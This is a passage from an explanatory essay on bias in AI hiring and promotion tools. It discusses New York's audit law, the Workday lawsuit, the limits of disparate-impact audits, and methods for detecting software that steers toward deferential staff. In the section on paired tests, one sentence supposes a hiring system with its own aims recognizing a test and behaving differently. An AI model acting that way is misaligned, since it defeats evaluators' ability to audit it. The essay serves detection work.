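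Other theoretical work gives this some support. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in the kind of market it models, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly when firms use a shared score strategically instead of just following it. Hedden and Raghavan also cite a proof that, when firms can choose how to rank candidates, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible. The loss is usually much smaller than half, but the guarantee still allows for a lot of bias.

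Competition should work best against a strong bias, in a market where some employers judge independently and can tell how well their staff perform. It does much less against a slight bias, which barely affects an employer's results. Suppose the insurance company's scores measure ability perfectly, except that the tool adds enough points for deferential writing to pass 25% of deferential writers and 20% of the others. The people who get in through the extra points are only slightly weaker than those they displace, so the average ability of those selected falls by about 0.005 standard deviations. The company would never notice the difference, and a rival that hired the displaced applicants would gain almost nothing. Yet over six stages the same preference would fill most of the top level with deferential people.

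A rival that uses a similar model will reject the same people and never find out how good they are. Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, each picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option happened to do badly early on, people could stop choosing it and never discover their mistake. This was more likely when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own. Employers that share data could similarly give up on a type of candidate after a few early hires do badly.

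Competition for good staff may even push employers towards similar models. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, firms got the best hires when they used the latest model from each of five companies. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

Monoculture also has advantages. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when everyone's results depend on one ranking. They also suggest combining many algorithms into one. In their simulations, firms that shared an average of all their estimates selected better candidates than firms that each used their own. Averaging would partly cancel preferences that differ between algorithms but keep any they share.

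Competition also corrects only the mistakes that cost employers money. An employee who refuses to carry out an improper order may protect customers or the public at her company's expense. Competition gives employers no reason to remove a preference for deferential staff if those staff are just as profitable as others, and a reason to keep it if they are more profitable.

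## What legally required audits have found

Competition gives employers little reason to look for a slight bias in their hiring software, so some governments now require them to check. The best public record comes from New York City, where employers have had to publish yearly audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023. About half of the audits researchers found contain at least one result below the four-fifths rule's threshold. But few employers have published an audit, and the law does not require them to check for bias by age or disability. Lawsuits can reveal other facts, but in the largest one, against Workday, the court has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

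### What New York City requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool" that an employer or employment agency uses for hiring or promotion, but the city defines the term narrowly. Software counts only if it produces a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

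In practice, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. If the insurance company's software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50, the company could say that the ranking is only one factor because the recruiter also considers experience and interviews, even though the ranking alone ruled out the other 950. Two employers with identical software can have different duties because they describe their hiring process differently. The law probably does not cover an LLM that drafts performance reviews, because it writes prose instead of giving a score.

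The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's guide to the rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor tests it for bias every year and the employer posts a summary of the results on its website and tells candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a human to assess them instead, but the employer can usually refuse. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

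The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. If the tool passes or rejects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants and calculates the impact ratio from those shares. The audit can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

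Comparing how many men and women score above the median can miss a disparity in the shortlist. Suppose half the insurance company's applicants are women, and men's scores are 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. About 54% of men and 46% of women will score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85 and satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the company shortlists only the top 5% of applicants, however, it will take about 6% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of about 0.66.

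Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audit results but sets no minimum impact ratio, so even a very low ratio doesn't break it. Other discrimination laws still apply. The audits also don't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, which is a serious omission because some LLMs are biased against older and disabled applicants.

### What the published audits show

The city does not seem to keep a public list of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organizations. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four fifths of the White rate. The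 rest had no clear pattern.

The 53% figure sounds worse than it is, because each report contains many ratios. The 13 separate reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 ratios, about 30 each, and 96% of them were above 0.8. The remaining 4% average out to about one per report. Chance can also produce a low ratio when a group is small. So the audits show that some tools had large racial gaps in their results, but not that half of the tools discriminate.

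On the other hand, missing data could hide real gaps. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for far more applicants than it was known for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose that *s* of a group's *n* known applicants passed, and that another *x* applicants did not say which group they belong to. If all *x* of them belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

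*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

The lower figure assumes that none of the extra applicants passed, and the higher one assumes that all of them did. If the insurance company's software passed 80 of 400 women and 80 of 400 men, the published ratio of women's pass rate to men's would be 1. But if another 200 applicants who had not stated their sex were all women who failed, the true pass rate for women would be 80/600, or 13%, and the ratio would be 0.67.

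By this method, 70% of the ratios could actually have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants probably don't all come from one group. When they instead divided these applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, 28% could still have been below 0.8.

An employer's audit may also contain little or no data about its own applicants, because the law lets auditors combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers have the same number of applicants, half of them men and half women. Nine employers pass 20% of both groups, while the tenth passes 20% of men and 10% of women. The combined ratio of women's to men's pass rates is 0.95, and the tenth employer could publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens,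 Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses. They could not establish why, but combined data is one possible explanation.

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function. Employers can also exclude certain periods from the data if they disclose this, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company makes software for these audits, discuss the law's limitations, including its metrics and the reliability of the data.

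Some vendors ignore these limits when they describe their results. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

The audits also can't yet show whether a bias lasts, and the claim about steering depends on that. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Without version numbers, it was also hard to tell whether a tool had changed between audits.

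### Employers that published nothing

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, and some may have posted an audit where it was hard to find. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer should have published one, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

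Employers also have a financial reason not to publish poor results. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, while publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination claim. If employers with poor results keep them private, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues saw were above 0.8, and they suggest this may be because employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies.

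DCWP relies on complaints to enforce the law, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published their study. An applicant who does not know that software ranked her has little reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized DCWP's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

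In the review, the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that DCWP had missed among 32 companies. DCWP had found only one problem among them. This count comes from a compliance vendor's page, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), so it is less certain than the review's overall verdict. The 17 instances are potential rather than proven violations, since a violation is hard to prove without knowing how much weight a company gives its software.

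DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it predicts stronger enforcement. DCI sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so it would benefit if more employers had to buy one. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. That study might fill part of a large gap in the evidence, because Gerchick and colleagues found no audit that dealt only with promotion.

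### What the Workday case could reveal

A lawsuit can uncover records that an employer or vendor would never publish, because each side can demand evidence from the other. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs say that Workday's tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. Workday denies this. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* reports the company's position that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously for bias.

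On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary permission for a collective action about age only, in US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). The case is therefore at an earlier stage than the term "class action" suggests. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). People who had applied through Workday since September 2020, and were 40 or older at the time, could then join, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 did so.

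In June 2026 Judge Lin rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to dismiss parts of the case. She let the plaintiffs bring claims under California's employment discrimination law, although many of them live and applied for jobs in other states. The plaintiffs argue that Workday designed, trained and operated the tools at its California headquarters, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. If they win on this point, California's law could protect applicants across the country from software made in the state. The court then refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed the age claims, as Morse (2026) reports in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*.

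In September the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to let them represent everyone the tools had screened, and submitted statistics from an expert. According to Duane Morris, they claim that rejections of Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from the expected number, and rejections of women more than 15. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for differences like these, but the figures don't measure how large the gaps in pass rates are. If each group had a million applicants and about 20% passed, a gap of one percentage point would be about 18 standard deviations, with an impact ratio of 0.95. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the gap would have to be about ten points to reach 18 standard deviations.

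Even a large gap would not prove that the software caused it. Black and White applicants may have applied for different jobs, for example, and Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The alleged bias is also the opposite of that in most of the paired tests, where newer LLMs slightly favoured women and Black applicants. This doesn't refute the claim, because the disputed features are different software, built by two companies and trained on different data.

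The plaintiffs also point out that many rejections came within hours, often at night or on weekends. That suggests automation, but not necessarily AI, since a simple rule that rejects anyone without a required licence would work just as fast.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse the wider class and break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, ranked or screened the great majority of the 15,000 people. It also says that 112 of the employers had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups.

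The argument about identical outcomes is weak because any employer rejects or ignores most applicants. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's figures of 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A more useful test would compare the gap between Black and White applicants at the 112 employers before and after they turned the feature on. Changes at the other employers over the same period would show what might have happened without it.

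That test may be impossible for the age claim, which has progressed furthest in court, because Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. A settlement could end the case before the public learns much about how the tools score people.

Private lawsuits matter more in the United States now that the federal government has become less active. In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact claims, which challenge a practice for its effects rather than its intent. The order applies at least to claims brought by the federal employment regulator, but it does not stop private plaintiffs such as Mobley.

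### Internal checks and rules elsewhere

Companies can also find bias themselves. Amazon's engineers discovered that its recruiting tool filtered out women's résumés, and the public learned about it from press reports in 2018. A company's engineers can examine a tool's training data and individual scores, while an outside auditor may see only a table of selection rates. But companies have no general duty to disclose what they find, so the Amazon case does not show how many other firms have looked for a similar problem or found one.

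Other governments have chosen different rules. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). These duties may help individual applicants, but they do not produce public impact ratios like New York's. The Workday case may make software vendors subject to California's discrimination law. Colorado passed a broader AI law covering hiring in 2024 but postponed it. The EU classes hiring and promotion software as high-risk, but its rules for that software do not apply until 2 December 2027, so they cannot yet add much evidence.

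### How much of the market remains unseen

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the New York law, so the gap does not mean that 96% are breaking it. But outsiders cannot tell how many of these companies use a tool that affects who gets hired. Workday, just one vendor, says more than 11,500 organizations use its software, though many do not use its AI features.

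The published audits can reveal a large race or sex gap in a tool if the employer decides that the law applies and has good data. The lack of low ratios between men and women is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias. An employer whose audit showed a ratio of 0.9 could publish it and keep using the tool, but a bias of that size, repeated over several promotions, could noticeably change who holds the top posts.

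## Why comparing protected groups misses other kinds of steering

Better data and stricter enforcement would fix many of the faults in New York's audits, but the audits would still miss most steering that isn't based on demographics. A disparate-impact audit compares outcomes between legally protected groups, usually by impact ratios, so it can detect a preference only if it affects those groups differently.

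Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the insurance company over two years. Half of the men and half of the women write in their cover letters that employees should carry out decisions they disagree with. The software passes 15% of the applicants who write this and 5% of the others.

| | Hold the opinion | Do not hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who applied | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Men who passed | 75 | 25 | 100 |
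| Women who applied | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Women who passed | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The company's audit reports an impact ratio of 1.00, because 100 men and 100 women passed. But 150 of those 200 people hold the opinion, so the share who hold it has risen from 50% to 75%. The *w* for the opinion is 3, much higher than for race or sex in the paired tests of current models. An auditor who compared people by opinion instead of sex would have found a ratio of 0.33.

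### When the ratio carries no information

The result does not depend on how strong the preference is. Suppose a share *q* of a group has some trait, and the tool passes a fraction *a* of the people with the trait and a fraction *b* of those without it. The group's selection rate is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

If *q*, *a* and *b* are the same for men and women, their selection rates are also the same. The impact ratio is then 1 whether the tool ignores the trait or selects only for it. So the ratio cannot show whether a tool selects for a trait if the trait is equally common in the audited groups and the tool treats it the same way in each. Collecting more data or raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would not help under these conditions.

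An audit can detect a tool's preference for a trait if that preference differs between groups. If the software rewarded the opinion only in men, it would pass 100 men and 50 women, and the ratio would be 0.5. But the audit misses a preference that applies equally to everyone, which is more useful to someone who wants a compliant staff.

### Why auditors cannot simply check more traits

The most basic obstacle is that nobody records most traits. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator, adopted with other agencies in 1978. According to EEOC (2024), employers should keep records of their selection results by sex and by five racial or ethnic groups. The guidelines don't apply to age or disability discrimination, and they don't mention opinions or temperament.

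Even the records of race and sex are incomplete, and they may get worse. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) describes the EEOC's plan to abolish the yearly report in which employers with 100 or more staff count their workers by job category, race and sex. The EEOC sent the final rule to the White House for review on 9 November 2026. Some states, including California and Illinois, require their own reports.

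An employer could ask applicants for their opinions in order to audit how the software treats them. But many applicants would not answer honestly, and the employer would then hold a file of political views that someone could misuse.

The auditor must also name the trait in advance. Applicants differ in thousands of ways, and an auditor who tested all of them would get many false alarms. If the software ignored 100 traits and the auditor tested each at the usual 5% significance level, about five would seem to matter. Real preferences can also be hard to guess. Models prefer résumés that an LLM wrote, but an audit by sex would not reveal this if men and women used chatbots equally often, and few auditors would have thought to record who used one.

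Audits can also miss gaps that build up over several promotions. New York's law requires a separate audit of each tool. Under the EEOC's guidelines, agencies first examine the whole selection process for a job, and if the final result shows no adverse impact (a substantial gap between groups), they usually do not examine the individual steps. Neither approach follows people through several promotions. Suppose 60% of the company's male applicants and 40% of its female applicants write deferentially, and the software favours deferential people with a *w* of 1.25 at hiring and at each of five promotions. Women's impact ratio is between 0.95 and 0.97 at every stage, but 0.79 over all six stages.

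Yearly totals can hide a preference even if someone measures the trait. Suppose the company fills 200 posts a year from equal numbers of deferential and other candidates. The software treats both groups equally for 188 posts, but uses a *w* of 3 for the 12 most senior ones. Deferential candidates get nine of those 12. The year's total is 103 deferential people and 97 others, a ratio of 0.94.

This happened with race in the pymetrics records. Among applicants who stated their race, the company's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately and found that in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Grouping the positions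 by occupation was enough to hide almost all of the low ratios.

A steered trait can also look like a qualification. The insurance company's software might give deferential writers higher marks for "communication" or "fit", and a manager reading those headings would have no reason to object. The company could check whether the marks predict good work, but the guidelines require this check, known as validation, only if a procedure has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group. In the example with 2,000 applicants, the ratio between men and women is 1.00. If the racial groups also had similar ratios, the guidelines would not require the company to show that the opinion is related to the job.

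Validation might not expose the preference anyway. If the company measured performance by managers' ratings, and its managers liked deferential staff, the marks for communication would seem to predict performance.

### What the law covers

US employment law mostly protects listed categories. National Law Review's *The State of Employment Law* (2025) lists the federal categories as race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability, age, citizenship status and genetic information. Some states add others.

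A disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the main federal law on discrimination at work, starts from such a category. According to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026), the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The men and women whom the insurance company rejected for their opinion could not show a disparate impact, because neither sex did worse than the other.

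Political opinions have some legal protection, but it varies by state. Private-sector employees have no federal protection from discrimination based solely on political affiliation, according to National Law Review's *Political Affiliation Discrimination* (2025), an overview by employment lawyers. It lists 23 states and Washington, D.C., as offering at least some protection, and 19 states as offering none.

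Existing laws cover different things. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Laws Protecting Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity Against Employer Retaliation*, a legal blog post, quotes many of them. New York bars employers from refusing to hire someone for lawfully running for office, campaigning or raising political funds outside work. Washington, D.C. protects applicants who belong to a political party or endorse one. New Mexico makes it a felony to dismiss an employee over political opinions, but the quoted passages of its law do not mention applicants. Axios' *Where you can't get fired for political speech* adds that Colorado and North Dakota ban firing people for lawful activity outside work, including speech.

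A tool that rejected members of one party could be illegal in Washington, D.C. and legal in Texas. Many laws against political discrimination concern what an employer does because of someone's politics, and it is unclear how they would apply to an accidental preference in software. They also don't protect applicants who write bluntly. An applicant who once challenged a superior would usually have to rely on another law, such as one that protects whistleblowers or union supporters.

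EU law covers somewhat more. The Employment Equality Directive of 2000 forbids direct and indirect discrimination at work based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and other directives cover race and sex. "Belief" includes philosophical beliefs, but the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that it does not include political ones. Some member states, such as France, protect political opinions under national law.

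The EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, also restricts the processing of data that reveal political opinions or trade-union membership. This makes it harder for an employer to screen applicants openly for their politics, but it may also make it harder for an auditor to collect the data needed to detect accidental screening. Neither the directives nor the GDPR protects deference or writing style as such.

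A trait the law does not list can still matter if it is linked to one the law does list. Title VII does not mention criminal records, for example, but in 2012 the EEOC warned employers that rejecting people who have them could disproportionately affect applicants of some races or national origins. The EEOC withdrew that guidance on 28 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Arrest and Conviction Records* (2026).

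The withdrawal is part of the federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's employee selection guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department says the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. In October, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw its interpretive guidance, probably including the part on identifying adverse impact (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). The opinion does not bind courts or change Title VII, and New Jersey and Illinois have strengthened their own laws.

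### Whether correlated traits reveal steering

Steering on traits such as opinions, hobbies and ways of writing should have some effect on the impact ratios, because these traits vary with age, class, sex and ethnicity. But the effect is often too small to bring the ratio below 0.8.

Suppose half of the 2,000 applicants still hold the opinion about carrying out decisions, but more men than women hold it. If 55% of men and 45% of women hold it, the software passes 105 men and 95 women, and the ratio is 0.90. If 60% of men and 40% of women hold it, the ratio is 0.82. The ratio falls below 0.8 only if the gap is more than 22 percentage points. At 62% and 38%, for example, the software passes 112 men and 88 women, a ratio of 0.79. In each case, 75% of those who pass hold the opinion.

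A gap of 22 points is large. If men scored half a standard deviation higher than women on some personality trait, which would be a big difference for such a trait, about 60% of men and 40% of women would be above the midpoint, and that gap of about 20 points would still be too small.

A weaker preference needs an even larger gap to bring the ratio to 0.8. If the sexes apply in equal numbers and half of all applicants have the trait, that gap is (*w* + 1)/(9(*w* − 1)).

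| *w* | Share of those selected who have the trait | Gap between men and women at which the ratio reaches 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 56% | 100 points |
| 1.6 | 62% | 48 points |
| 2 | 67% | 33 points |
| 3 | 75% | 22 points |
| 5 | 83% | 17 points |

With a *w* of 1.25, the ratio would be exactly 0.8 even if every man had the trait and no woman did. A preference of that size or smaller therefore cannot push a single-stage ratio below the threshold through correlation alone. But over six stages, the same preference can fill most of the top level with people who have the trait.

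There is good evidence that résumés contain such correlations. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés for 100 real job descriptions from Singapore. They had a model write one résumé for each job, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One version might mention volunteering at a mosque, another building computers. Besides the original, which had none of these details, each résumé had 40 versions that differed only in them.

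The models could infer the applicant's ethnicity and sex almost perfectly. On a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for sex. The applicant's languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, but the models needed several weaker clues to infer sex. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 for sex when it saw only the languages (about what guessing would give), 0.77 with the activities added, and 0.98 when it saw everything.

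The added details also changed the results. The models scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Since the details were irrelevant to the jobs, all 41 versions should have tied for the top score, but the average group had a top-scoring résumé in only about 30% of jobs, and in 24% when the models had to explain their scores. The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged 6 to 7 points. Chinese men generally did best and Malay women worst.

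A gap of 6 or 7 points matters when the average is this low. If the best and worst groups were equally far from the average, the impact ratio would be about 0.81 without explanations and 0.74 with them. So an audit by ethnicity and sex might well have flagged some of these models.

But the groups' results differed much less from each other than from the 100% that indifferent models would have produced. Some of the remaining variation is probably arbitrary, because a one-point difference is enough to break a tie. Some could also come from models consistently favoring certain hobbies or activities among people of the same group, which a comparison between groups would miss.

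The experiment also used stronger correlations than most real résumés contain. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details and say their results do not estimate real rates of discrimination. Some of these details might be relevant to a job, since membership of a robotics club could suggest technical ability. Ethnicity is probably much less closely linked to an applicant's willingness to follow orders than to the languages she speaks, so this study is better evidence about cultural traits than about deference.

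An auditor with enough data could look for smaller gaps. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 may still show adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant. If 55% of men and 45% of women held the opinion, the auditor would need about 14,000 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the resulting gap. The insurance company would take 28 years to receive that many applications, though a large vendor could collect them quickly.

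Even then, the auditor would learn that men do slightly better, but not that an opinion was the reason. The vendor might respond by adjusting the tool until men and women passed at the same rate. Pymetrics tried to remove such gaps from each of its models before clients used them. This is a sensible way to reduce sex discrimination, but it can also remove the only evidence that the tool favors people for another reason.

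Suppose 62% of men and 38% of women hold the opinion, and the vendor gives extra weight to another quality more common among women. Now 10% of each sex passes, but within each sex the software still passes people who hold the opinion three times as often as the rest. The impact ratio rises from 0.79 to 1.00, while the share of successful applicants who hold the opinion falls only from 75% to 74%.

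### Audits with a different purpose

Nobody designed these audits to find steering, which is a fair answer to anyone who calls them useless. Employers have a long record of excluding women and minorities, and an audit that finds a large gap between groups gives regulators and applicants evidence to act on.

So a good audit result is not evidence about other kinds of steering. A vendor whose tool selected men and women at similar rates cannot conclude from this that the tool has no unwanted preferences. Stricter audits of the same kind would protect more people from discrimination but still would not test for other preferences. This makes it easier to believe the fifth step of the claim about steering, that nobody notices, at least for traits such as deference. It is not evidence that any tool has such a preference.

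Finding one would take a different method, such as a paired test of the trait itself. The state laws on political opinions do not solve this problem, because an applicant rejected by software for an opinion will probably never know why. The employer can check much more easily, since it has the applications and the tool. But if its audit shows a ratio of 1.00, it may see no reason to look further.

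## Tests that could find steering, and what each needs

An employer that wants to look further can test the software or study the people it selects. Tests of the software are quick and can detect small preferences, but they work best when someone has already guessed which trait the software favors. Studies of the people can reveal a trait that nobody suspected, but most employers have so few staff that finding a slight preference this way would take decades.

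### Testing for a suspected trait

The simplest method is a paired test of the trait itself. Suppose the insurance company suspects that its software favours deferential people. It takes 1,000 old cover letters and makes two versions of each, which differ by one added sentence. In one version, the applicant says she carried out a plan that her manager had chosen. In the other, she says she told her manager that the plan had a flaw. The company runs both versions through the software and compares how many of each pass. For this test, the company only needs to submit applications and see the results.

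Deference is harder to edit than a name because an applicant who spots a flaw also shows judgment, and the software might reward the judgment instead. The company could ask several people to rate the versions for competence and keep only the pairs they rate equally. It should use many different sentences, since a model may react to one particular phrase. It also needs some pairs that differ only in trivial wording, to measure how often the software changes its decision for no reason.

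The test should resemble real use, because the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found appeared mainly with realistic instructions. It also needs many pairs, because a single answer cannot reveal this kind of bias, as Betley and colleagues point out.

A paired test can detect a preference but cannot show whether it came from an accident of training, a person or the system's own aims. It can also miss a preference that appears only in some situations, such as decisions about senior posts. A system with aims of its own might recognize a test and behave differently, though none of the hiring experiments has shown this.

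The company can also study its real applications with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature adds to the score when the others stay the same. People or a model first record features such as experience, qualifications and deferential phrases in each application. Suppose the software gives 2 points for each year of experience and 1 point for deferential writing. If deferential writers average five years of experience and the others average six, the deferential writers' average score will be 1 point lower. A regression that includes experience will show the 1-point bonus for deferential writing, but one that leaves it out will make it look as if the software takes a point away.

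This is the method's main weakness, because nobody can code everything that might matter. The method's advantage over a paired test is that an analyst can test dozens of features on one set of files without inventing sentences. It requires the applications and their scores, which employers and some vendors have but outside researchers usually lack.

How hiring software changes the staff depends on what the recruiters it replaces favoured, as well as on what the software rewards. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill 2020) compared the weights inside one company's hiring algorithm with its actual effects on different kinds of candidates, and found that the two often pointed in opposite directions. An algorithm can mark down inexperienced applicants and still help them, if the recruiters it replaces marked them down more. Similarly, software that slightly favours deference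 could make the insurance company's staff less deferential if its recruiters had favoured deference strongly.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose two equally large groups pass at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about this many people in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

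The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Distinguishing a 10% selection rate from 12.5% takes about 2,500 people per group, while distinguishing 10% from 11% takes about 14,700, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

A firm that makes 40 senior promotions a year cannot collect that much data. At these rates, it would have about 360 to 380 candidates a year. If half of them have the trait, the firm needs 14 years of records to detect the larger gap and nearly 80 years to detect the smaller one.

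Tests of the model avoid this limit because the firm can run the model on as many files as it likes. The firm could take files from past years, write some new ones, and make two versions of each that differ only in the trait being tested. It would then ask the model whether to promote the candidate in each version. If changing the trait alters 5% of the decisions, about 630 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 2.5 percentage points between the two versions' promotion rates.

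The files must differ from each other, because running one file 630 times would measure the model's reaction to only one person. The trials also show only what the model recommends, not how often the promotion committee follows it. To measure that, the firm has only 40 real promotions a year to study, unless it also asks managers to judge invented files.

### Searching for traits that nobody has named

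A company with no particular trait in mind can compare the text of the applications the software passed with the text of those it rejected. A simple program can find words that are more common in one group. An LLM can read samples from both and suggest differences, for example that successful applicants more often describe following procedures. The company has to compare people with similar qualifications, or it will mainly find that the software favors experienced applicants.

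A search like this will produce false alarms, so the company should look for suspicious traits in half of the files and test them on the other half. If it finds ten, testing each at the 0.5% level instead of 5% keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but requires about 70% more people. The search can find only traits that show in the text. If an LLM reads the files, it may have the same bias as the software and classify deferential prose as good writing instead of flagging the deference.

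Another option is to score the same files with an unrelated model and read the files on which the two sets of results differ. Suppose the company's software and the second model each pass 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 150 people are on both lists. The software's list includes 110 deferential writers (55%), and the second model's includes 100 (50%). If 80 of the 150 people on both lists are deferential writers, so are 30 of the 50 passed only by the software (60%) and 20 of the 50 passed only by the second model (40%). The difference grows from 5 to 20 percentage points, which makes it easier to notice, and someone has to read only 100 files.

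This comparison is best at finding a preference that someone planted in one product, because an engineer at one vendor normally has no influence over a competitor's model. It is much worse at finding preferences that arose by accident in training, because models from different developers often share mistakes and biases. The company also has to know which model its vendor uses, since two products with different names may run on the same one. Even a clear disagreement doesn't show which model has the unwanted preference, so people still have to judge the files.

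### Advancing some applicants at random

Some traits, such as how a person reacts to an improper order, appear only after she starts work, so an employer can't observe them in the applicants it rejects. Li, Raymond and Bergman faced this problem in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of a large US company where they could see hiring outcomes only for applicants it had interviewed.

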